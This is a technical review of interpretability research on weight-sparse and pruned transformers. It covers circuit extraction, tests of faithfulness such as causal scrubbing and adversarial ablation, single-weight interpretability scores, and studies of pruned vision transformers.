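The embedding of the token `[` writes to three residual channels. A head in layer 2 adds these up in one value channel, which is active at every open bracket. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so all positions get the same score and the head averages the value over the context. With *b* open brackets among *n* tokens, the head writes a number proportional to *b/n* to channel 1249, and the model uses this number as the nesting depth.

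A head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. It uses channel 1249 as its query and has an attention sink, an extra term in the denominator that absorbs attention when the other scores are low. If every token has the same key *k* and the sink has score *z*, the share of attention that goes to the tokens is

$$\frac{n\,e^{qk}}{n\,e^{qk} + e^{z}}$$

When the query *q* is small, nearly all the attention goes to the sink and the head writes almost nothing. Once *qk* is well above *z*, attention shifts almost entirely to the tokens, and the head writes a positive value to channel 1079, which makes the model predict `]]`.

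Averaging is a poor way to count because the result depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one bracket gives 0.05 and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list continues to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model can be expected to predict `]` instead of `]]`. The opposite error can occur with a flat list if a comment before it contains an unmatched `[`, since two brackets in perhaps 25 tokens give 0.08.

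Gao and colleagues found both errors in the full, unpruned model. A stray bracket in a comment made it close a flat list with `]]`. As nested lists got longer, the average was taken over more tokens, the activation of channel 1249 fell, and the model eventually produced the wrong ending.

Small language models might fail on long lists for many reasons, so that failure alone would be weak support for the circuit. The support is stronger because the model's errors closely followed the activation of channel 1249, and the stray bracket caused an error in the direction that the circuit predicts. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which Gao and colleagues take to show that the weakness is not peculiar to sparse models. The dense models might be averaging brackets too, but the shared failure is not enough to rule out an unrelated cause.

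The published circuit simplifies the model's computation. Attention layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, mostly amplifying what layer 2 has written there. Replacing layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007, while removing it raised the loss by 0.004. The researchers concluded that layer 3's contribution was largely redundant, left it out, and scaled up layer 2's output to compensate. They did something similar with an MLP near the end of the network. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition and is safe only when the parts really are redundant.

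### What else the circuits connect to

An analyst who already has a task can ignore every edge that pruning removes, but someone reading the model without a task in mind would have to look at all the edges attached to a component. Gao and colleagues therefore counted the edges between the quotation circuit's components (two neurons, a query-key channel and a value channel) and the rest of the network. They found 41, of which the circuit uses 9, and are optimistic that someone could have discovered this circuit without the task.

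The bracket circuit is much more entangled. Its six channels have 283 edges, or about 47 each, compared with about 10 per component in the quotation circuit. The researchers left out parts that would add another 1,217 edges. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without prompts from the task.

The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, falls in between, with 100 edges on seven channels. It resembles the two-head circuit for A B C A B described at the start. If a variable is called `current`, one head copies that name to the position of the token `set()` where the code defines the variable. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that position and copies the type from there. Gao and colleagues say they believe the model works this way, and they consider the circuit only partly disentangled.

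Even in the quotation circuit, only some nodes keep a single meaning across all the pretraining data, and the rest remain polysemantic. Wider models might have fewer of these. The sparse models have thousands of units per layer, while sparse autoencoders often have millions, so concepts may still have to share units.

A node with one meaning can also be hard to explain if its exact activation matters. To test for this, Gao and colleagues replaced the activation of every node in a circuit with one of two values, depending on whether the activation was above a threshold. Many circuits still worked, although the results were noisy. Others need more than two values. For example, one node in the bracket task has three meaningful levels, which correspond to no list, a flat list and a nested list.

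Models with more nonzero weights did better on this test, while models with fewer did better on the count of edges. One possible explanation is that a network with few connections has to carry more information through each of them, and uses the size of the activation to do so. In any case, a smaller circuit is not always easier to explain, because each of its nodes may need a longer description.

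### Testing single weights

Extracting a circuit for one task reveals little about what its parts do on other text. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could predict, across the whole training distribution, when an individual weight matters.

They set one nonzero weight to zero, run the model over a large body of text, and record how much its predictions change at each position. They then show a language model the positions that account for most of the change and ask it to write a rule in a few lines of Python. The rule can refer to the current token and up to eight tokens on either side. By default they collect 100 candidate rules for each weight and keep the best.

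To score a rule, they switch the weight on only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not. Let $L_{\text{on}}$ be the loss with the weight always on, $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss with it always off, and $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$ the losses in the two mixed cases. The score *s* is

$$r = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_{\text{on}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{on}}}, \qquad v = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_{\text{on}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{on}}}, \qquad s = \min(r,\ 1 - v)$$

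Here *r* is the share of a weight's effect restored when the weight is on only where its rule applies, and *v* is the share restored when it is on only elsewhere. A weight counts as interpretable if *r* is at least 0.75, *v* is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions. One weight in Gao and colleagues' sparse model passes almost perfectly. Its rule applies to the keywords `import` and `from`. Keeping the weight on only at those words restored all of its effect, and keeping it on only elsewhere restored none.

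The limit on how often a rule may apply stops rules from passing too easily. A rule that applied to a random 40 per cent of positions would recover about 40 per cent of the effect, leave 60 per cent to the other positions, and score 0.4. No random rule can be expected to score above 0.5. But the best of 100 candidates might still fit chance features of the text that the language model saw, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the rules again on new text.

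They tested four models: the sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. In the sparse models, 17 to 35 per cent of nonzero weights passed a single check on new text, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in the dense ones. A stricter test used ten separate samples of new text and required each weight's score to stay reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. The rates fell to 15 and 9.6 per cent in the two sparse models and to 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in the two dense ones.

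The stricter test widened the gap because scores in the dense models depended more on which text the researchers used. In the sparse models, 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores between weights persisted from sample to sample, compared with 47 per cent in Pythia-70m. The advantage of the sparse models also remained when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the passing mark, the number of candidate rules or the language model that wrote them.

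The absolute rates are much less certain. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved them by up to 30 percentage points, which is more than the strict rates. The rules also cannot express everything a weight might respond to, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and this can greatly lower a weight's score. One weight in the quotation circuit, which reduces the model's tendency to predict a closing quote while the string is still open, had a best score of −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token and 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens.

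Many of the failures involve weights that barely affect the model. One neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 86 incoming weights, 66 had effects too small to analyse. The other 20 fall into groups with recognisable roles, although not all of them passed the test individually. Some raise the activation on verbs of speech, others lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and several respond to punctuation.

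Even with these allowances, the low rates are a problem for anyone who hopes to interpret an entire sparse model weight by weight. If 15 per cent of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed, a model with a million of them would have 850,000 without one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that most of the parameters are explained if we include the zeros, which need no explanation, but in a model where 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, this would be true however obscure the rest were. A rule that passes also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

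The rates are less discouraging for circuits, because the weights in a circuit are not a random sample. In the quotation circuit, the edge from channel 207 to neuron 863 scored 0.99 and the edge from channel 205 to neuron 2790 scored 0.98. Other incoming weights of the same two neurons, which the circuit does not use, scored as low as 0.00 and 0.34. An analyst can therefore find a readable circuit in a model where most other weights have no known rule, and even that circuit's neurons can have unexplained inputs.

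## Testing whether an isolated circuit is the real one

Gao and colleagues' extraction method finds a small set of nodes that performs a task when all other nodes are ablated. This result doesn't show that the full network uses the same nodes in the same way. Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit computes the task as the full network does, beyond giving the same answers. In a faithful circuit, each node plays the same role in isolation as in the intact network, and the circuit includes everything that matters for the task.

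### Faithfulness as a score

Many researchers use the word for something weaker. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), for example, uses "functional faithfulness" to mean only that a circuit can perform the task on its own. Others compute a score, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does:

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

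Here *m* is average performance on the task, *M* is the full model, *C* is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. Suppose *m* is the margin by which the model rates the right token above the alternatives. If the margin is 4 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 3.7 for the circuit, the score is 0.9. If the circuit's margin is 5.5, the score is 1.5. A score above 1 is a warning sign because it means that parts outside the circuit were lowering performance, and so had some influence on the answer.

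The score also depends on how researchers do the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-scored a well-known circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. The score changed depending on whether nodes or edges were ablated, what values replaced the ablated activations, and whether the circuit distinguished between token positions.

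A high faithfulness score does not guarantee that a circuit is safe to act on. *CircuitKIT* (2026) used ten methods to rank the parts of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, then removed 30 per cent of the model's structure according to each ranking. Methods with higher faithfulness scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). This result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and permanent removal is a harsher test than swapping activations. Still, it is a reason not to treat the score as a general measure of whether a circuit is right.

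### How the wrong circuit can pass

Suppose a network's score for the right answer on one prompt is the sum of five contributions: 1 from the proposed circuit, and 2, −2, 1 and −1 from four other nodes. Each of those four nodes' contributions averages zero over ordinary text, so mean ablation sets it to zero. The full network and the circuit alone both score 1, and the network without the circuit scores 0. The circuit therefore passes as both sufficient and necessary, even though the other four nodes also affect the answer. If we removed only the node that contributes 2, the score would fall to −1 and the network would get the answer wrong.

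Ablation can also change what the surviving nodes do, because it changes their inputs. More than one set of nodes can pass the same ablation test, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuit non-uniqueness. The paper measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. Two ten-edge circuits that share two edges have an overlap of 2/18, or about 0.11. Both may be real if the network has two ways of computing the answer, but then neither fully explains how the network computes it.

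Extraction makes all these problems worse because it searches for a set of nodes that performs the task. A network with 10,000 nodes has more than $10^{87}$ subsets of 30 nodes. Training a mask tries only a tiny fraction of these subsets, but it favours those that lower the task loss, whether or not the full network computes the answer that way.

A mask search can find a subnetwork that performs a task even when the full network never learned it. Drori cites earlier work in which similar masks performed well on vision tasks in networks with random weights. Those weights were untrained, so the performance must have come from the choice of mask. A trained network offers far more useful components to choose from, and a mask could likewise combine them into a computation that the network itself never performs.

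### Drori's replication

Drori tested this worry in February 2026. He trained sparse transformers on a collection of simple stories, following Gao and colleagues' training method almost exactly, and extracted circuits for three language tasks:

- In the pronoun task, the model completes a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". The names came from a list of five male and five female ones.
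- In the two-name task, the prompt has the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right answer is "him" or "her", to match the first name.
- In the punctuation task, the model ends a short sentence with a full stop or a question mark. Drori kept only sentences that a dense model already handled well.

The main result mostly held up. On the two tasks with names, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at any given loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so his results don't directly test the sixteenfold difference in edges.

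The circuits also looked interpretable. In the two-name task, for example, one node was positive when the first name was female and negative when it was male, and it lowered the model's score for "him". The attention head that fed this node attended mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. An analyst could easily have accepted this explanation without testing it further.

Drori then tested the extraction method on a nonsense task. He kept the prompts from the pronoun task but changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Training on stories would not teach a model to do this. Yet the method found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95 per cent for the "right" token. The real pronoun task needed around ten nodes for a similar loss. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but finding a 30-node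 circuit with a low loss is still not enough to show that a network performs a task at all.

One circuit for the real pronoun task also omitted the step by which the full model finds the name. All the circuit's attention nodes belonged to a single head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contained none of this head's query or key nodes, so within the circuit the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its value nodes were strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. With ten tokens, a value of 1 at the name and 0 at the others, equal attention passes on 0.1, while a head that gives the name 90 per cent of its attention passes on 0.9. The weaker signal still points to the right pronoun.

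Some nodes changed their meaning after extraction. One node in a two-name circuit was negative on female names, but in the full model it was positive on male names. This change may be fairly harmless. If ablation removed an input that had added 1 at every name, activations of 1 for male names and 0 for female names would become 0 and −1, leaving the difference unchanged. Other changes are harder to dismiss as harmless. In the circuit, a second node's activation at the end of the prompt indicated the gender of the first name, but in the full model it did not depend on the first name. A node in the punctuation circuit distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question or a statement.

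### Circuits that fail on new prompts

The two-name task allows a more direct test because two rules fit the prompts that Drori used for extraction. The two people in those prompts always had opposite genders, so a model could get the same answers by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

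The largest model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89 per cent on opposite-gender prompts and 81 per cent on same-gender ones, counting only "him" and "her". Drori ran the extraction on this model 100 times with different random starting masks and orderings of the data, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits captured only the wrong rule and gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts.

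The full model may use the wrong rule a little, which would fit its slightly lower probability on same-gender prompts. But that rule can't be its main method, or the model would usually fail on those prompts. The results also varied between runs, so an analyst who ran the extraction once could have reached either conclusion about the model, depending on the random seed.

*Interpretability illusions in the generalization of simplified models* (Friedman and colleagues, 2024) shows that a simplified version of a model can generalise differently from the original. Testing a circuit on new kinds of prompts is therefore a useful check, which larger circuits can also fail. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of image classifiers, circuits in the sparsest models were larger than those in the dense model but still slightly less faithful on held-out data.

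Drori faults the extraction method rather than sparse training, and a better method might find faithful circuits in the same models. His results also don't discredit every circuit that Gao and colleagues described. Their account of bracket counting correctly predicted errors in the full model, including its failure on long lists. The choice of mask could not have produced those errors. The other circuits have less support of this kind.

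### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Setting ablated activations to zero, rather than to their averages as Gao and colleagues did, may have made Drori's circuits less faithful. Drori used zeros because they usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss.

Zero ablation probably makes it easier for the search to find a circuit that performs well without being the real one, because it removes a node's average contribution as well as its variation. If a node's activation averages 5 and a later unit receives it with a weight of 0.2, setting the node to zero lowers that unit's input by 1 on average. By choosing which of thousands of nodes to ablate, the search can use these shifts to adjust the constant input to the remaining units without enlarging the circuit.

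This would also explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found that mean ablation tended to give higher faithfulness scores than zero ablation on two of three tasks, and similar scores on the third. Its method adds nodes in order of estimated importance instead of training a mask to lower the loss. The shifts caused by zero ablation are then more likely to do damage, because no mask is trained to select the helpful ones.

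In hindsight, Drori thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. But with mean ablation, the circuit for the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes, which he found disappointing for such a simple task.

Mean ablation isn't safe either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it can put a network into states that never occur in normal use, but argue that this should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for an ablation chosen at random, but less so for a trained mask, because training selects the ablations that help. Mean ablation also would not have prevented the missing attention pattern in the pronoun circuit, because a head attends equally to all positions when they are given the same average query and key.

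### How normalisation inflates a small circuit

Rescaling the residual stream can make a few surviving nodes look much more powerful than they are. Suppose that, just before the final scores, the stream is a vector of length 10 with a component of 3 in the direction of the right answer. Dividing the vector by its length reduces this component to 0.3. If an extracted circuit writes 0.3 in that direction and nothing else, the vector has length 0.3, so the same division raises the component to 1. After rescaling, the circuit has more than three times the original effect, although its contribution was only a tenth as large.

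Drori found that the residual stream was indeed smaller after extraction, so the final normalisation scaled it up more. To stop this, he ran the full model on each batch of text, recorded the numbers it divided the stream by, and reused them when he ran the circuit. In the example, the circuit's 0.3 would then become 0.03. To match the full model's 0.3, the circuit would have to contain enough nodes to write the whole 3.

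Freezing the scale this way made the circuits much larger at the same loss, as this explanation predicts. In the larger of two models, circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the two-name task, but in the smaller model they generalised worse. Drori found this surprising. He tuned the extraction settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so the difference may partly reflect lucky or unlucky settings. He still thinks it is right to freeze the scale, but it doesn't solve the whole problem.

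Freezing the scale would also be less effective if a later step could undo it. Gao and colleagues' final rescaling of the circuit's scores could do so, since multiplying by ten would turn the 0.03 back into 0.3.

### Checking against the intact model

Gao and colleagues' necessity test, which removed each circuit from the otherwise intact model, guards against some of these errors. But it shows only that the full model depends on some of the circuit's nodes, not that the circuit is complete or that its nodes keep the same roles. In Drori's pronoun circuit, removing the value nodes would presumably hurt the full model too, because the attention head would have nothing to copy. The circuit would then pass the test even though it had lost the attention pattern.

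A finer test compares individual edges. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) ablated each edge of a circuit twice, once in the circuit and once in the full model, and compared the damage on four tasks. Every edge that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges mattered a little to the circuit and not at all to the full model. This test covers only edges already in the circuit, so it cannot reveal an important edge that the extraction left out.

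Drori looked for important nodes that circuits leave out. He ablated nodes in the full model one at a time, ranked them by how much the task loss rose, and checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined did poorly on this test. However, many of the missing nodes were active on most text and had no obvious meaning. He suspects they mainly keep other activations in their normal range, as a constant would, so he is not convinced a good circuit has to include them.

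### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a procedure that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests an explanation of a circuit as well as the choice of nodes. Gao and colleagues summarise it as two conditions:

1. If the explanation treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, exchanging them should not affect performance.
2. If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value that it takes on ordinary text should not affect performance.

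In the quotation circuit, for example, one channel records which kind of quotation mark opened the string. If that is all it records, replacing its value in one double-quoted string with its value from another should not change the output. If the output does change, the exact value carries information that the explanation leaves out.

The second condition is stricter than mean ablation and can reveal nodes that cancel each other. In the earlier example with five contributions, mean ablation removed 2, −2, 1 and −1 together and left the score at 1. Suppose we instead give the first of those nodes its value from another text, where it contributes −2. The score becomes 1 − 2 − 2 + 1 − 1 = −3, so the node does affect the score.

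Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Some tasks meet the first condition, but many do not. In early tests, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They think some form of causal scrubbing will be necessary before anyone can be fully confident in such circuits.

Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but may be too strict, partly because small errors add up. Suppose 10,000 nodes outside a circuit each shift the answer by 0.02 in a random direction when their activations are replaced. Each node has little effect, but the total shift is typically about $0.02 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 2$, which could be enough to change the answer, so a circuit that captured all the important steps might still fail the test.

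### Random and adversarial ablation

Another approach is to vary which parts outside the circuit are ablated. If those parts don't matter, the network should give the same answer whether all, some or none of them are present. In the example with five contributions, there are 16 ways to keep or remove the four other nodes, and the score becomes negative in three of them, so a few random trials would probably reveal the problem. In a large network the harmful combinations may be much rarer, and it can be necessary to search for them instead of relying on random trials.

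Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this in a small language model. They first split its weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents, which take the place of nodes in their circuits. The adversary is an optimisation procedure that gives each piece *i* a factor $m_i$, where 0 removes the piece and 1 leaves it intact, and looks for the factors that do the most harm:

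$$\max_m\ \text{loss}(m), \qquad m_i = 1 \text{ inside the circuit}, \quad 0 \le m_i \le 1 \text{ outside it}$$

Testing every combination would take far too long, so the adversary starts from some set of factors and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss.

One test used the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers extracted one circuit in the usual way, by ablating everything else completely, and another that had to withstand random and adversarial ablation. The first had six pieces and the second had 150. They gave "her" these probabilities:

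| Treatment of the pieces outside the circuit | 6 pieces | 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All ablated | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Ablated by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Ablated by the adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit's six pieces form two pathways that almost exactly match the strongest pathways in the large circuit. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost". The small circuit also passes a modest test on a new prompt, predicting "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But it predicts more confidently than the full model because it leaves out the pathways that favour other words. If the adversary restores a damaging selection of those pathways, the six pieces cannot counteract them.

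Random ablation did not reveal this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues also extracted a circuit that only had to withstand random ablation. It had 14 pieces, and it failed against the adversary as badly as the six-piece circuit.

In another example, the model has to close an angle bracket after `< u , v`, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.547. In the full model, removing the pieces that write layer 1's attention output at the last token lowered the probability to 0.015. But in an isolated circuit of 158 pieces, with everything outside it fully ablated, removing the same pieces left the probability at about 1. Someone looking only at this circuit would wrongly conclude that the model did not need them. Under adversarial ablation, removing them lowered the probability to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

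Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same fault affects most methods that find circuits by training masks. That seems likely, since those methods also reward a circuit for working under one particular ablation. But Bushnaq and colleagues did not test Gao and colleagues' circuits, and it is still unclear how often the fault leads to a seriously wrong explanation.

An adversary can also be too strong. Parts of a network that play almost no role in a task still produce a little noise, and an adversary with enough freedom can combine that noise to change the answer. The test would then reject circuits that most people would consider correct. Making the adversary use the same factors for a whole batch of text can limit this, because it then can't exploit the noise in each input separately.

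The result of an adversarial ablation test depends on how long the adversary searches. In a test of the whole decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary ablate only pieces that they had marked as unimportant for the given text. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They do not have a fully satisfying answer to how much resistance a circuit should have, but they suggest requiring enough to withstand the ablations that someone would realistically perform when studying or editing the model.

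Stricter tests can also make circuits much harder to interpret. The circuit for "her" grew from six pieces to 150, and the researchers did not try to understand all of it. If a stricter method enlarged the circuits in sparse and dense models by different factors, the sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues reported would change. Drori therefore proposes repeating their comparison once an extraction method can find faithful circuits.

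## Making an existing network sparse

Gao and colleagues trained their sparse models from the start under a limit on edges, so a circuit in one of those models may not exist in any dense network that people already use. Making a trained dense network sparse would be more convenient. Engineers have long done this to save memory and computation, but it does not necessarily make the network easier to understand.

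### Magnitude pruning and Wanda

The simplest way to prune a whole model is magnitude pruning, which sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. It is the top-k rule described earlier, applied after training instead of after every step, and it likewise ignores the activations that the weights multiply. Wanda, a method that Sun and colleagues published in 2023, takes the activations into account. It runs the network on a sample of inputs *x* and gives the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* the score

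$$s_{ji} = |w_{ji}| \cdot \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_x a_i(x)^2}$$

Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring incoming weights of each unit *j*. In the example for the top-k rule, it would keep the weight of 0.5 on an activation of 10, while magnitude pruning would keep the weight of 2 on an activation of 0.1.

Removing many weights usually lowers accuracy, so engineers then finetune the network by training the remaining weights a little longer. As with the earlier methods, neither score reflects what a connection means.

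### Why a trainable subnetwork need not be readable

Interest in the subnetworks that remain after pruning grew with the lottery ticket hypothesis. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that a large network with random starting weights already contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that could have learned the task by themselves. To find them, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from the start of training or soon after, and trained again. The pruned networks reached about the same accuracy as the originals in about as many training steps, and some learned faster and ended up more accurate. Frankle and Carbin hoped to use the hypothesis to speed up training, design better networks and improve the theory of why training works.

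A winning ticket may be no easier to interpret than the original network. It does everything the network learned to do, such as distinguishing a thousand kinds of object, so it doesn't isolate any one function. The procedure also selects weights by size, so it can keep a unit that responds to both cats and cars if that unit's weights are large. Too many connections may also remain to analyse. If each unit has 1,000 inputs and pruning removes 90 per cent of them, 100 remain, which makes 10,000 two-step paths into each unit.

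In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether pruning changes how many units people can interpret. They pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, by 20 per cent at a time, resetting and retraining the surviving weights after each round. To find out what a unit responds to, they compared the parts of each image where it was most active with regions people had labelled with a colour, texture, object or scene. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5 per cent of the combined area.

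Among the 2,048 units examined, the number of interpretable ones hardly changed until only 16.8 per cent of the weights remained, then began to fall at about the point when the network's accuracy did. All three networks trained from different starting weights showed this pattern. With 89 per cent of the weights removed, nearly 80 per cent of the units that had been interpretable in the original network still were, and about 70 per cent of those still matched the same concept. So slightly more than half of the originally interpretable units kept their concept, even though retraining almost from the beginning could have changed it.

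This is good evidence that moderate pruning does not make units less interpretable by this measure, but weak evidence about polysemanticity. The test is lenient. If a unit's active region and the labelled region each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 10 pixels is enough, because 10 of the 190 pixels they cover together is just over 5 per cent. A unit also needs to match only one concept, and it still counts if it responds to others. Pruning could therefore have made units more or less polysemantic without changing the count.

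### Circuits in a pruned vision transformer

Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* (March 2026, later revised) addresses the same question about circuits. It mainly studies DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang used Wanda to remove 70 or 90 per cent of the weights, then finetuned the pruned models for two passes through the training images. Some models trained on the correct labels, while others trained to reproduce the dense model's predictions (distillation).

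In the first version, circuits at 70 per cent sparsity had 2.5 times fewer edges than circuits in the dense model, but included 42 per cent of the nodes, compared with 29 per cent in the dense model. Zhang concluded that pruning spreads a computation over more units. However, that version compared a finetuned, pruned model with a dense model that had not been finetuned, so it could not separate the effects of pruning from those of finetuning.

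The revised version adds a control, a dense model with the same finetuning. One measure of a unit is how well its activation alone separates pictures of one class from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average over the most important units in the last block was 0.853 in the dense model before finetuning, 0.773 after finetuning, and 0.791 in the model pruned to 70 per cent and finetuned on labels. So finetuning caused the drop, and pruning slightly reversed it. Without the control, the drop would have looked like damage from pruning. In DeiT-B, an older vision transformer, pruning lowered the score, so it had no consistent effect on single units.

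To extract circuits, Zhang chose 100 of the 1,000 classes and trained a mask over the model's 74,160 nodes for each class. Each circuit only has to distinguish pictures of its class from other pictures. Like Gao and colleagues' method, the extraction uses mean ablation and penalises every node kept, but it adds three safeguards against misleading results.

Zhang rewarded a circuit for agreeing with the full model's decision, not for matching the correct label. Masks trained on labels could find circuits that the model doesn't use, which is the same problem as in Drori's nonsense task. For example, Zhang searched for a circuit that responded to one class with the score for an unrelated class, and found one that was 92.9 per cent accurate on new pictures.

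The second safeguard limits normalisation, which can make a few surviving nodes look more powerful than they are. Each normalisation step divides by the full model's scale or the circuit's, whichever is larger, so it can never amplify a circuit's signals more than the full model would. Zhang first tried always using the full model's scale, but the activations sometimes grew too large for the computer to represent, and nine circuits shrank to nothing.

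Finally, Zhang compared circuits that were equally faithful to their own models, using Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here *p* is the share of pictures on which the circuit and the model agree, and $p_c$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a heavily pruned model recognises a class in 10 of 100 pictures. A circuit that always answers "no" agrees with the model on the other 90, but chance agreement is also 90 per cent, so κ is 0. For each class, Zhang took the smallest circuit in each model that reached a common value of κ.

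### More modular weights, but no smaller circuits

Pruning made the weights more modular. Zhang divided the nodes of each MLP block into 12 groups by spectral clustering, which the next section explains, and measured how much less the groups were connected to each other than in copies with shuffled weights. A larger gap means that the weights divide into groups more cleanly than chance. But the circuits did not get smaller:

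| Model | Modularity gap | Gap when shuffling leaves the zeros in place | Extra nodes per circuit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | – | – |
| 70% pruned, trained on labels | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 90% pruned, trained on labels | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The dense model's circuits contain about 15 per cent of the nodes, or roughly 11,000. An increase of 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points adds 420 to 620 nodes, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero in all four models. Finetuning does not explain most of the increase, since circuits in the label-trained model at 70 per cent sparsity were still 0.58 points larger than those in the finetuned dense model.

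These results are compatible because groups in the weights need not correspond to tasks. If they did, pruning should have made circuits for related classes, such as two kinds of bird, more distinct from circuits for unrelated ones. In the dense model, related classes shared slightly more nodes than unrelated ones, and pruning left this difference almost unchanged. The middle column also shows that much of the larger gap comes from where the zeros are. When shuffling rearranged only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the gap at 70 per cent sparsity was 0.33, the same as at 10 per cent.

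Whether pruning enlarges circuits is less certain. Without the limit on normalisation, the distilled models' circuits were smaller than the dense model's, by 0.18 points at 70 per cent sparsity and 2.32 points at 90 per cent, though neither difference was statistically significant. The difference in size also depended on the order of the training pictures. At 90 per cent sparsity, the distilled model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's when all the pictures of the target class came first, but 1.46 points larger when pictures from the same 20 classes were shuffled.

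Pruned models are also more fragile. When Zhang ablated a random tenth of the nodes in DeiT-B, the dense model kept 58 per cent of its accuracy, the model pruned to 70 per cent sparsity kept 35 per cent, and the one pruned to 90 per cent kept 7 per cent. Extraction may therefore have to keep extra nodes to prevent this damage, even if the task depends on no more nodes than before. When Zhang replaced ablated activations with values from pictures of other classes, the increase in nodes per circuit almost disappeared at 90 per cent sparsity but remained at 70 per cent. The safest conclusion is that pruning did not clearly reduce the number of nodes per circuit.

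The dense model's circuits seem to pick out weights that matter. Zhang pruned the model to 70 per cent without finetuning it, and its accuracy then averaged 70 per cent across the 100 classes. Restoring only the pruned weights inside a class's own circuit, less than 4 per cent of the weights in the transformer blocks, raised this to 84 per cent. In a comparison using equal numbers of weights, restoring those inside the circuit undid 94 per cent of the damage, while restoring those outside it undid 8 per cent.

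### Counting weights and counting nodes

Counting a circuit's nodes and counting its edges give opposite impressions of its size because a circuit can lose edges without losing nodes. If pruning removes 70 per cent of a network's weights fairly evenly, a circuit with the same nodes as before keeps only about 30 per cent of its edges.

This is close to what happened in DeiT-III. The dense circuits contained 22.8 per cent of the dense model's weights, and the pruned circuits contained 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points more of their models' surviving weights. At 70 per cent sparsity, a circuit therefore contained about 24 per cent of the remaining 30 per cent, or 7 per cent of the original number. The circuits shrank only because the network had fewer weights, not because the task used a smaller share of them. The blocks originally had 84.9 million weights, so a typical circuit went from roughly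 19 million edges to 6 million, which is still far too many for an analyst to read.

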